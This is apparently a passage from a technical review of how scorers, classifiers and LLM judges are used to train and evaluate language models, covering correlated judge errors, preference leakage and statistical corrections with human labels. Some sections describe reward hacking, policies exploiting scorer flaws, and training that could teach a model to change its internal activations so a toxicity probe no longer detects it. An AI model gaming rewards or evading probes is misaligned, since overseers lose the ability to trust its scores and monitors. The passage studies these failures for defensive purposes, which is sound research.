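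To see how this pattern can arise, suppose a classifier flags 120 outputs, 100 toxic and 20 harmless. If detoxification removes 95 of the toxic outputs and 8 of the harmless ones, 5 toxic and 12 harmless outputs remain. Toxicity has fallen by 95%, but 71% of the remaining flags are wrong. Lowering the score further would then mostly suppress harmless text.

Many of the false alarms mentioned an identity group. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the outputs with a Perspective score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". That model's predictions had also worsened more for text about women and ethnic minorities, and for text in African American English, than for the comparison groups. Perspective scored a continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in what the researchers call White Aligned English. Human raters found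 similar, very low toxicity after both. The classifier's bias had thus affected both the model and its evaluation, and only the human ratings distinguished the two effects.

### Preference pairs from an internal toxicity probe

A scorer can also be a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of its text. It estimates, for example, whether the model is writing something toxic. Developers hope to use probes for traits that are hard to see in the output, such as dishonesty. But training against a probe may teach the model to change its activations without changing its behaviour, so the probe no longer detects it.

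Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model without alignment training. They had a text classifier label the model's replies to toxic comments, then fitted each probe to predict those labels from the model's activations for 500 replies. Each probe is therefore a copy of a text classifier. The model then wrote five new replies to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, they paired the reply with the lowest probe score, as the winner, with the reply with the highest, as the loser, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they made pairs in the same way using the text classifier's scores.

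After training, they measured how toxic the model's replies were and whether probes could still detect toxicity. They tested held-out probes, fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Source of the preference pairs | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
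| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three kinds of labels reduced toxicity from the 23% of replies that were toxic before training. The text classifier's labels did best, but by only three or four replies out of 100, and the same classifier decided which replies counted as toxic. Surprisingly, toxicity was still easy to detect after training on the probe's labels but became harder to detect after training on the text classifier's labels (last two columns).

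Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to prefer the replies that the probe selects creates pressure to keep the features that the probe uses. The result comes from a single training run, and they describe their measurements as noisy. Few toxic replies remained to test the probes on. Wehner and Fritz also can't tell whether the model stopped representing toxic replies internally or still represented them while writing harmless ones.

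The method also put little pressure on the probe. The probe scored replies from the starting model once, before training began, so the policy never received a reward for new activations that fooled it. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, which lets training adjust the activations. The AUC of the single probe used in training was 0.942, down from 0.974 without the penalty, while toxic replies fell only from 38% to 35%. New probes still reached 0.973, so a developer could recover the information about toxicity by fitting one.

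## What a test by the same or a related scorer can show

The easiest way to evaluate a trained policy is to score its new outputs with the same scorer that labelled its training data. This is circular validation, and so is a test by a different scorer that shares the first one's errors. Testing on new prompts can show that the policy's high scores carry over to prompts outside its training set, but it doesn't make the test independent or show that the scores are right.

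### The argument and its missing premise

Developers who rely on such a test usually reason like this:

1. Before training, the scorer agreed with people about which outputs were good.
2. The trained policy gets high scores from the scorer.
3. People would therefore approve of the trained policy's outputs.

The conclusion also depends on the scorer still agreeing with people about the trained policy's outputs. Nobody measured that agreement, because those outputs didn't exist yet.

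Suppose a scorer passes 98% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. If half of the starting policy's outputs are good, the scorer and people agree on 96.5% of them. Training then rewards outputs that pass, and continues until every output does. The policy may have learned to write good outputs or the kind of bad outputs that the scorer passes. The pass rate is 100% either way, so a developer can't use it to determine which happened.

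*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When the self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps stood still, and the total commute time was about 25 times as high.

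In all five of the team's environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint pushed the true reward below the base policy's. One of the five was RLHF, with a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The team did not train a policy on the large model for comparison because they had found that a policy could hack the large model too.

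Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far the agreement measured before training can be trusted. Let r be the correlation between score and target under the starting policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in target ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. For single replies, it is the average factor by which the trained policy's outputs have become more likely, minus 1. Best-of-n sampling is a convenient example because its χ² is known exactly. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores.

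| Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in score | χ² | Guaranteed gain in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.3 | none |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | none |

The score improves in every row, but the guaranteed real gain soon shrinks and is gone by 32 answers. This is a worst case, and the real gain may be much larger if the scorer's errors don't fall among its highest scores. Still, the guarantee disappears even with a respectable correlation of 0.8, and picking the best of 32 answers is mild optimization compared with a long run of reinforcement learning.

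The agreement before training may also be less reliable than it looks. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares several judges and finds that they differ in what they favour, such as whether they prefer longer answers. It warns that a judge's overall accuracy against human preferences can hide these biases. A policy may learn to exploit a bias even if it barely lowers the judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs.

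### How closely a test can depend on the labels

Developers often know that reusing the same scorer is a weak test, so they use a different one. How much this strengthens the test depends on what the two scorers have in common.

| Scorer used for the test | Errors it can reveal | Errors it is likely to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer that made the labels | Errors of the learned reward that the scorer doesn't make | All of the scorer's own |
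| Another scorer trained on the same data | Quirks of one network or training run | Mistakes in the data's labels, and gaps in what the data cover |
| A relative from the same model family | Errors from one model's size or fine-tuning | Errors from shared pretraining data and methods |
| A different model following the same written criteria | One model's misreadings of the criteria | Whatever the criteria leave out or get wrong |

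The Jigsaw test nearly fits the second row, since it evaluates rewards recovered from the s-nlp classifier, which was also trained on Jigsaw data. The story-writing experiment belongs in the third row because it uses Qwen3 models throughout.

The evidence gives little reason to treat the last row as a real second opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with "decision models", a different kind of automated judge, on the same rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to high effort, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The errors could come from reading the rubrics too literally, from conventions the rubrics don't state, or from similar training. The data can't separate these causes, but the effect for a developer is the same.

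### What shared errors do to a second opinion

Suppose a scorer is wrong on 10% of 1,000 cases, each with two possible verdicts, and a second scorer, also wrong on 10%, is used to check it. If their errors are independent, the checker repeats 10 of the first scorer's 100 errors and catches the other 90. If they share 80 of their errors, the checker catches only 20.

| Cases out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Four in five errors shared |
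|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Only the scorer wrong (error caught) | 90 | 20 |
| Only the checker wrong | 90 | 20 |
| Both wrong (error missed) | 10 | 80 |
| Verdicts that agree | 820 | 960 |

The checker's accuracy is 90% in both columns, so the developer can't use accuracy to tell which situation they are in. Agreement is misleading because it is higher with the poor checker (96%) than with the good one (82%). A developer who takes high agreement as reassurance would choose the checker that misses 80 errors over the one that misses 10.

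Current models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs from RewardBench, where their accuracy averaged 92%. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. A second judge would therefore catch about 36% of the first one's errors. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where accuracy averaged only 71%, it would catch about 28%.

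Choosing a judge from another company didn't help. On RewardBench, the errors of two frontier judges had an average correlation of 0.42 if the judges came from different companies and 0.40 if both were Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but the small judges were right just 66% of the time, which limits their use as checkers. Going by these averages, a small judge would catch a little over half of a frontier judge's errors but also dispute about a third of its correct verdicts.

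Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in RewardBench's labels. At 92% accuracy, each judge disagreed with only about 30 labels, so a few wrong ones could matter. Good judges all disagree with a wrong label, which looks like a shared error. For example, if 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges made independent errors on 5% of pairs, a second judge would appear to be wrong in about 45% of the cases where the first did. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some at random, but only for the small judges, which make so many errors that a few wrong labels have little effect. The 64% figure is therefore probably too high, though wrong labels would have to be quite common to explain all of it.

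*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of multiple-choice questions, avoids some of this difficulty by measuring how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened 42% of the time among 349 models on one leaderboard, where guessing would give 13%, and 60% of the time among 71 models on another, where guessing would give 33%. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for such connections.

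Kim and colleagues then had one model judge the others, using its own answers as the key. The judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had missed themselves.

The four rows of the earlier table are therefore only a rough ranking. A different company's model can be as poor a check as a sibling of the classifier. Finding out how many errors two scorers share requires comparing both with labels that neither produced.

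### Preference leakage

Training can add to whatever two models already have in common. If a judge's relative helped to train a policy, the policy may have picked up the judge's tastes, and the judge then favours it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named and measured this effect. They distinguish three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that supplied the training data:

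- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers, producing three "students" per base model. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students' answers in pairs, on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0.

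The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate the same two students. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o picked its own Mistral student over Gemini's in 55.1% of cases, while Gemini picked GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. These win rates average 45.95%, and GPT-4o's is 19.9% above that average (9.15 divided by 45.95). Gemini's student won 63.2% of cases with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of the two excesses, 18.4%. When the two students are about evenly matched, the score roughly equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student.

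| Pair of judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

These effects are large wherever Gemini is involved. In the worked case, the two judges even disagree on which student is better. GPT-4o and Llama, however, show almost no leakage. Li and colleagues treat this pair as an exception, but a low score could mean either that neither judge favours its own student or that both judges share the same preferences and so overrate both students equally. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it can't detect a bias they share.

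For the same reason, a high score doesn't show which judge is further from human opinion. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and the team concluded from their votes that Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. The team also compared GPT-4's AlpacaEval rankings with LMArena's rankings from human votes. Three Vicuna models, which the team counts as GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher in GPT-4's list, a small shift among about 40 models.

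The team then varied the judge's relation to the data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students. The scores are averages over both benchmarks.

| Relation between judge and data writer | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data written by a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data written by a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 8.9% |
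| Same family, older versions as judges | 2.8% |

Passing the data through an intermediate student hardly weakened the effect. A developer could therefore train on data from an open model without knowing that the model was itself trained on GPT-4o's answers, then use GPT-4o as a seemingly unrelated judge. The low figure in the last row is harder to interpret, because the older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker, and a judge that chose at random would score zero.

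### Leakage through labels alone

In all these experiments, the related model wrote the texts that the student learned to imitate. Preference labels, which only rank another model's texts, pass on much less. Li and colleagues tested this case once. They trained Mistral 7B on human-written instruction data and had it write two answers to each prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini each labelled the pairs, and the team used DPO to train one student on each set of labels.

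The score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. The average of 5.2% is less than a quarter of the 23.6% for imitation. There was only one pair of students, and some of the effect may be noise. When the team reworded the judges' instructions in the main experiment, the scores moved by 2 to 3 points on AlpacaEval and by 3 to 10 points on Arena-Hard. The result suggests a small leak through labels. The large figures in the tables above do not apply to preference labelling.

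One round of DPO on fixed pairs is also weak optimization, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy keeps writing new answers and training on the judge's scores for them. In the gold-judge experiments, one policy trained that way learned tricks that worked on several judges.

### Why leakage is hard to detect

The judges did not recognise their own students' answers when asked, so any preference for those answers could not have come from recognising them. They were right 41% to 53% of the time when asked whether a given answer came from their student, and 30% to 52% when asked to pick their student's answer out of two. Guessing would give about 50% on either task. The students' texts do carry a clear signature of the model that taught them, because a small BERT classifier trained on their answers identified which of three students had written a text 82.4% of the time, compared with 33%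 for guessing.

Much of that signature is style. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, and to 9.8% when the format was neutralised. Asking a judge whether it is biased, or telling it to be fair, is unlikely to reveal this kind of preference.

A benchmark's organisers can avoid using a judge to grade itself, but they can't check for undisclosed links between the judge and the models it grades, because most developers don't publish where their training data came from. When Li and colleagues mixed the related model's answers with human-written or other data, the score rose with the share of those answers, and there was no threshold below which the effect vanished.

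### Correlation among toxicity classifiers as a check

Some researchers who train against a classifier test whether the result depends on that classifier. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small GPT-2 model to write prompts that draw toxic replies from other models. A RoBERTa hate-speech classifier scored the replies and supplied the reward. To check whether the red-team model had overfitted to this classifier, the team also ran two others on the replies of one target model, Dolly-v2-7B. RoBERTa's toxicity scores correlated at 0.95 with those of Unitary's classifier and 0.92 with those of ToxiGen's. The team concluded that the red-team model had not overfitted to a single classifier.

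The check does support that narrow conclusion. Suppose the scores were all 0 or 1, about half the replies were toxic, and the red-team model had also found some replies that only RoBERTa classified as toxic. Such replies could make up to about 2.5% of the total at a correlation of 0.95, and about 4% at 0.92. If most of the red-team model's success had come from such replies, the correlations would have been much lower.

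The figures would look just as good if all three classifiers made the same mistake. A harmless reply that all three score at 0.9 raises the correlation just as a toxic one does. Toxicity classifiers often mistake the mention of an identity group for abuse, so a red-team model could get high scores from all three by getting its target to mention such groups. The correlation also covers every reply from training, so it is weak evidence about the highest-scoring replies at the end, where overfitting would be worst.

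The team also had GPT-4 classify 3,000 replies from each red-teaming method. Its labels matched RoBERTa's on about 75% of them, which is less reassuring than a correlation of 0.95. In most of the mismatches, RoBERTa labeled the reply toxic and GPT-4 did not. The paper's grid of results implies that GPT-4 labeled 47% of RoBERTa's toxic replies non-toxic, but the precision of 0.71 printed beside the grid implies 29%.

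Another experiment in the same paper shows what a classifier's errors can look like, whether or not other classifiers share them. The team attacked Llama 2 Chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies, this time using ToxiGen's classifier to score the replies. They reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies. In the published examples, Llama politely refuses to answer odd questions. It replies that asking how many dogs can be in a litter makes no sense, and the classifier gives that reply a 67% probability of being toxic. A polite statement that cats can't be friends with humans gets 99%. These replies are silly, and a few might annoy someone, but hardly anyone would call them toxic.

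Sixteen people also tried to make Llama 2 write something toxic, and none of their 100 attempts scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues took this as evidence that automated red-teaming is strong. The result fits at least as well with the idea that the people were looking for real toxicity, which Llama 2 rarely produced, while the red-team model was finding the classifier's mistakes.

None of this proves that the check failed where the team applied it. They calculated the correlations on Dolly's replies, many of which were openly sexual or racist, and reported none for Llama's. But ToxiGen's classifier was one of the two used to validate RoBERTa. A classifier can agree closely with others on one model's outputs and be badly wrong about another's, so agreement on the first doesn't establish accuracy on the second.

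### When such a test is fair

A test by the same scorer is a good check of whether the optimisation worked. If a policy trained on a scorer's labels doesn't score higher with that scorer, something has gone wrong in the reward, the training or the code, and there is little point in paying people to judge the outputs. As in the gold-judge experiments, the test can also expose a policy that exploits errors the learned reward makes in copying the scorer, but not one that exploits flaws in the scorer itself.

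Researchers can measure exactly how well a method recovers a reward only when the true reward is artificial and known, because people don't have a numerical reward that could be observed and compared with the recovered one. The toxicity-classifier studies were sound in this respect. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone treats agreement with the classifier as evidence about toxicity.

A biased scorer can rank policies correctly. If it overrates two policies by 5 points each, the difference between their scores is still right. It is reasonable to rely on this when neither policy was trained with the scorer or a related one. The argument fails when only one of them was trained against the scorer, because that policy may have learned what the scorer overrates.

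The strongest defence of such a test is to have people judge a sample of the trained policy's own outputs. If the scorer agrees with them, including on the outputs it scores highest, it can fairly score the rest of that policy's outputs. Its relation to the training data then matters much less, because the agreement was measured after the policy had its chance to exploit the scorer. Kim and colleagues recommend such a check for every combination of model and judge, since a judge that is accurate for one model may overrate another. Further training against the scorer produces a new policy, so the check has to be repeated.

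## How human labels can detect and correct scorer errors

A sample of outputs that people have judged can correct a scorer as well as check it. If the scorer labels the same sample, the gap between its labels and people's labels estimates its error, and developers can subtract that error from its results on outputs nobody has judged. A few hundred human labels can correct many thousands of machine labels this way, though all the information about the target still comes from people.

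### Correcting a win rate

Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer a new policy's answers to the old policy's. A judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks the new policy in 62% of them. On 500 further pairs, which the developers draw at random from the same source, both the judge and people choose. The judge picks the new policy in 60% of these pairs and people pick it in 54%. The judge therefore overrates the new policy by about 6 percentage points, and the corrected win rate is

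62% − (60% − 54%) = 56%

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected rate is right on average, however biased the judge is, and that its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (D − b²)/m

Here p is the judge's win rate on the n pairs that only the judge labelled, D is the share of pairs on which judge and people disagree, b is the judge's bias, and m is the number of pairs with both labels. A realistic value for D is 32%, the rate at which GPT-5.2 disagreed with people about chatbot answers in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). The 95% interval is then about 5 points either way, so the real win rate could plausibly be between 51% and 61%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 500 pairs with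 both labels, so having the judge label another 100,000 would barely reduce it.

The estimate from the 500 human labels alone is 54%, plus or minus 4.4 points. The corrected estimate is slightly less precise, because a judge that disagrees with people on a third of pairs adds more noise than information. If the judge disagreed with people on only 10% of pairs, the uncertainty would fall to 2.9 points.

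*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight, λ:

people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 pairs − judge's rate on the 500)

A λ of 1 gives 56% again, and a λ of 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with the best λ it is at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.34, which gives 54.7%, plus or minus 4.1 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 570 of them, so the judge's 10,000 labels add as much precision as about 70 more human labels. If the judge and people disagreed on only 10% of pairs, the judge's labels would add as much as about 800.

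Drawing the pairs at random also matters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most corrections of this kind assume the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier results. A leaderboard that collects more votes on closely matched models breaks that assumption and needs a different correction, which the paper develops.

### Testing a model with an imperfect judge

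Prediction-powered inference doesn't distinguish between the kinds of mistakes the judge makes. Two related papers from 2026 describe these mistakes using the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of good outputs that it flags. Both papers assume that these rates are the same in the small human-labelled sample as in the large machine-labelled one.

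*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable outputs. For a model exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75%, or 30% of outputs. The test therefore compares the flagged share with a threshold of 30% instead of 25%, then lowers that threshold to allow for sampling error, including error in the estimates of the judge's two rates.

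With 10,000 machine labels and 100 human ones, 25 of them for failures, the bar drops from 30% to about 25%. To have an even chance of passing, a model then needs a real failure rate of about 19%, compared with about 18% using human labels alone and 24% if the developers knew the judge's rates exactly. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap". In this example, it removes most of the benefit the machine labels could have provided.

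The test keeps the chance of certifying a model that is over the limit at 5%, apart from an error that shrinks as the samples grow. That error can matter when the human sample is very small. In one of the paper's examples, a model misclassified 41% of tweets in a hate-speech dataset, against a limit of 30%, and the human sample had 25 tweets. The judge flagged all 8 of the model's mistakes in the sample, but also 9 of the 17 tweets that the model had classified correctly, which suggested a false positive rate of 53%. If the judge flagged every mistake and 53% of the correct classifications, it would have flagged more than half of the large dataset. It flagged only 45%, so the estimated false positive rate was clearly too high. However, the low number of flags counted as evidence of a good model in the test, which certified it.

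Adding a judge can also make the test worse than using human labels alone. The judge needs to be more accurate when the model fails less often. By the condition Feng and colleagues derive, the judge in the 25% example helps if the model's real failure rate is 20% but hurts if the rate is 10%, where half of the judge's flags are false alarms.

The team tried the test on small language models classifying toxicity in Jigsaw comments, and on SafeRLHF, a dataset of replies with human safety labels. In 1,000 repeated trials per setting, false certifications stayed around 5%. With good judges, the test passed more acceptable models than a test on the human labels alone, and with poor judges it often didn't. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than either, but estimating true and false positive rates lets developers see what is wrong with a judge and whether to replace it.

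Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate an LLM's failure rate from both human and judge labels. They use the human-labeled sample to set plausible ranges for the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-failures it flags. If the judge flagged 18 of 20 known failures, for example, the range for its TPR runs from 78% to 94%. They then find the failure rate, TPR and FPR that make all the labels most probable, keeping TPR and FPR within their ranges. This adds a small bias to the estimate but reduces its random variation.

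Their theorems cover a simpler case, where the developer fixes each rate at a single value. If that value is wrong, some bias remains however many labels there are. When 5% of outputs are failures, an error in the false positive rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the true positive rate, so developers of fairly safe models should worry most about getting the false positive rate right.

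On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard corrections, roughly as much as 10% more human labels would. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating its rates separately in each group lowered the error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

### Reusing a correction on another model

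Correcting a judge's scores on one policy with error rates measured on another can make the comparison between them less accurate. Suppose policy A is right 60% of the time and policy B 65%. The judge accepts 80% of A's right answers but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's answers include less explanation, and it accepts 20% of wrong answers from either. It then accepts 56% of A's answers and 52.5% of B's, so B already looks 3.5 points worse even though it is the better policy. Correcting both figures with the rates measured on A gives 60% for A, which is right, and 54% for B, which widens the gap to 6 points.

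Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. He had LLM judges grade answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions and measured each judge's quality on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The errors in a correction shared across models are inversely proportional to this score, so they are largest for weak judges. Prediction-powered inference performed better in Fiedler's simulations because it uses human labels for each model being compared.

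### Correcting the training loss

The same subtraction works for training. Xia and colleagues have the judge label the human sample as well as the large dataset, and then minimise

loss on the machine labels − average of w × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label)

The first term covers the large dataset and the second covers the human sample. The weight w is 1 if both contain the same kind of answers. On average, the two terms with the judge's labels cancel, which leaves the DPO loss that human labels would have given.

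Mixing human labels with scorer labels does little to correct the scorer's error. In the earlier example, the scorer favoured A in 73% of its 10,000 labels, while people chose A only 20% of the time. Adding 500 human labels to the mixture barely changed the result. The corrected loss uses the same 500 labels to estimate the scorer's error, then subtracts that estimate from the average over all 10,000 scorer labels. A's share becomes 73% − (73% − 20%) = 20%, so B gets the higher reward. Adding more scorer labels makes the mixture worse but does not harm the corrected loss.

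Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, apply the same idea to image generators and show what it does to individual labels. Pairs without a human label keep the judge's label. On pairs with one, the corrected label is

judge's label + k × (human label − judge's label)

where k is the total number of pairs divided by the number with human labels. If half the pairs have human labels, k is 2. When the judge's label is 1 and the human label is 0, the corrected label is then −1, which pushes the policy further towards the human choice than an ordinary label could.

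The scorer's mistakes remain in the labels of every pair that people did not label, and training removes their effect only where those pairs share a feature with the human sample. In the dialect example, the scorer always rejected the dialect answer, while people preferred it half the time. After the correction, the average label on such pairs is 50%, so a reward with a single weight for dialect fits best when that weight is zero. A network that memorised each pair separately would learn nothing from the correction about pairs that people did not label. It could also lower the loss without limit on pairs with labels below 0 or above 1, which is one reason the theory assumes bounded rewards.

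The judge must also be independent of the human labels used for the correction. If developers fit the judge to those same labels, its measured error will be close to zero even if it is often wrong on other examples.

### When the two samples contain different answers

Developers often take their human labels from an older dataset, whose answers came from a different model than the machine-labelled answers did. The weight w adjusts for this difference. To compute it for a pair of answers, Xia and colleagues divide each answer's probability under the model that wrote the machine-labelled answers by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones, then multiply the two ratios.

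Suppose the older model wrote long answers 20% of the time and the new one does so 40% of the time. A long answer gets a ratio of 2 and a short one a ratio of 0.75. Each human-labelled pair is weighted by the product of its two ratios, so a pair with two long answers counts four times and one with two short answers counts 0.56 times. If the judge overrates long answers, this weighting increases the correction to reflect the new model's larger share of them. The developers have to estimate the ratios, and errors in the estimates leave some of the bias in place. These errors matter less if the judge and people rarely disagree.

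### Results on sentiment, summaries and dialogue

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Xia and colleagues compared training on mixed labels, on corrected labels, and on target labels for every pair. They also applied a related correction to IPO. The table gives win rates against the starting policy for sentiment, the reference summaries for summarization, and the dataset's preferred replies for dialogue.

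| Task and method | Target labels from | Results judged by | Mixed | Corrected | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, IPO | Sentiment model | Sentiment model | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Summaries, DPO | People | GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, DPO | People | GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, DPO, weaker judge | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
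| Summaries, IPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, IPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |

The correction beat mixing in every row, and with DPO it always did nearly as well as training on target labels. However, only two rows use target labels from humans, and a model judged the results in those rows too. In the last three rows, the same model supplied the target labels and judged the results.

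A bigger problem is that Xia and colleagues made the machine labels by flipping 40% of the target labels at random, except in the row with a weaker judge. Random flips don't change the order of the rewards, so these runs show only that the method can undo noise, which is easier than undoing a bias. The weaker judge, Qwen3-1.7B, made its own errors and agreed with the target on 62% of pairs. With its labels, the correction closed about 60% of the gap between mixed and target labels.

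The choice of training method sometimes mattered more than the correction. In another summarization test with real judges, an uncorrected offline form of IPO won 74.6% of comparisons and the corrected method won 67.8% when the policies sampled more randomly.

A revision from December 2026 uses judges deliberately biased towards the first answer, longer answers or answers they would be likely to write themselves. These judges agree with the target on 63% to 67% of pairs. Xia and colleagues report that the correction still does better than mixing and comes close to training on target labels. This is a fairer test of bias, but Claude Haiku 5.5 replaces the human labellers on summaries and dialogue, so the experiments no longer have a human target.

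### A test with people at both ends

Pham and colleagues trained image generators on 1,250 pairs of images labelled by people and 3,750 pairs labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text. They also used human evaluators. On one dataset, Qwen's labels matched people's on about 83% of pairs. Its labels tended to favour a consistent style, whereas people gave more weight to photographic realism.

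About 20 raters then compared images from the trained generators without knowing which generator made each one, on around 800 pairs per comparison. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected generator to the one trained on mixed labels 57.3% of the time for visual quality (95% interval 53.7% to 60.8%) and 54.1% of the time overall (50.4% to 57.7%). They showed no clear preference on how well the images followed the prompt. A generator trained on 5,000 human labels won 54.0% of the time overall against the corrected one, so a quarter of the human labels gave most, but not all, of the benefit.

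Automated scores also fit the theory. On a second dataset, where Qwen agreed with people on 93% of pairs, there was less bias to remove, and the correction improved scores less. It also helped little when the labels came from the generator being trained, which had already learned from the same human labels. These effects are modest and come from image models, but they are the most direct evidence that the correction moves a policy towards what people prefer.

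### Synthetic training pairs and a human test set

Developers who can't afford enough human labels to correct the training data can still use the labels they have as a test set. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) did this in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, which studies replies to pupils who have made a mistake in mathematics. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite tutors' replies to be better or worse in one respect, such as whether the reply locates the mistake. They took the labels from the instructions, so a reply that Claude was asked to improve counts as better than the original. This produced 11,346 training pairs. Four people with postgraduate degrees in computing then compared ordinary replies to produce a test set of 414 pairs.

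Two annotators checked a sample of the synthetic labels and agreed with 97% and 92% of them. But a small reward model trained on the synthetic pairs picked the reply people preferred in only 69% of the test pairs. A reply that Claude has deliberately made worse is easier to spot than the weaker of two ordinary replies, and the researchers had also chosen many test pairs that were close in quality. A developer who checked only the synthetic data would have expected the reward model to be much more accurate.

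Adding one group of synthetic pairs to training pairs derived from earlier human ratings raised accuracy to 74%. This figure is probably too high, because Petukhova and Kochmar tried many combinations and picked the best using the same 414 pairs on which they measured accuracy. With two other base models, the best combinations gave little or no gain. Still, 69% compares well with the 58% to 67% that prompted language models achieved when labelling human-judged pairs directly, and with 64% for a public reward model 16 times as large.

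### Conditions for a valid correction

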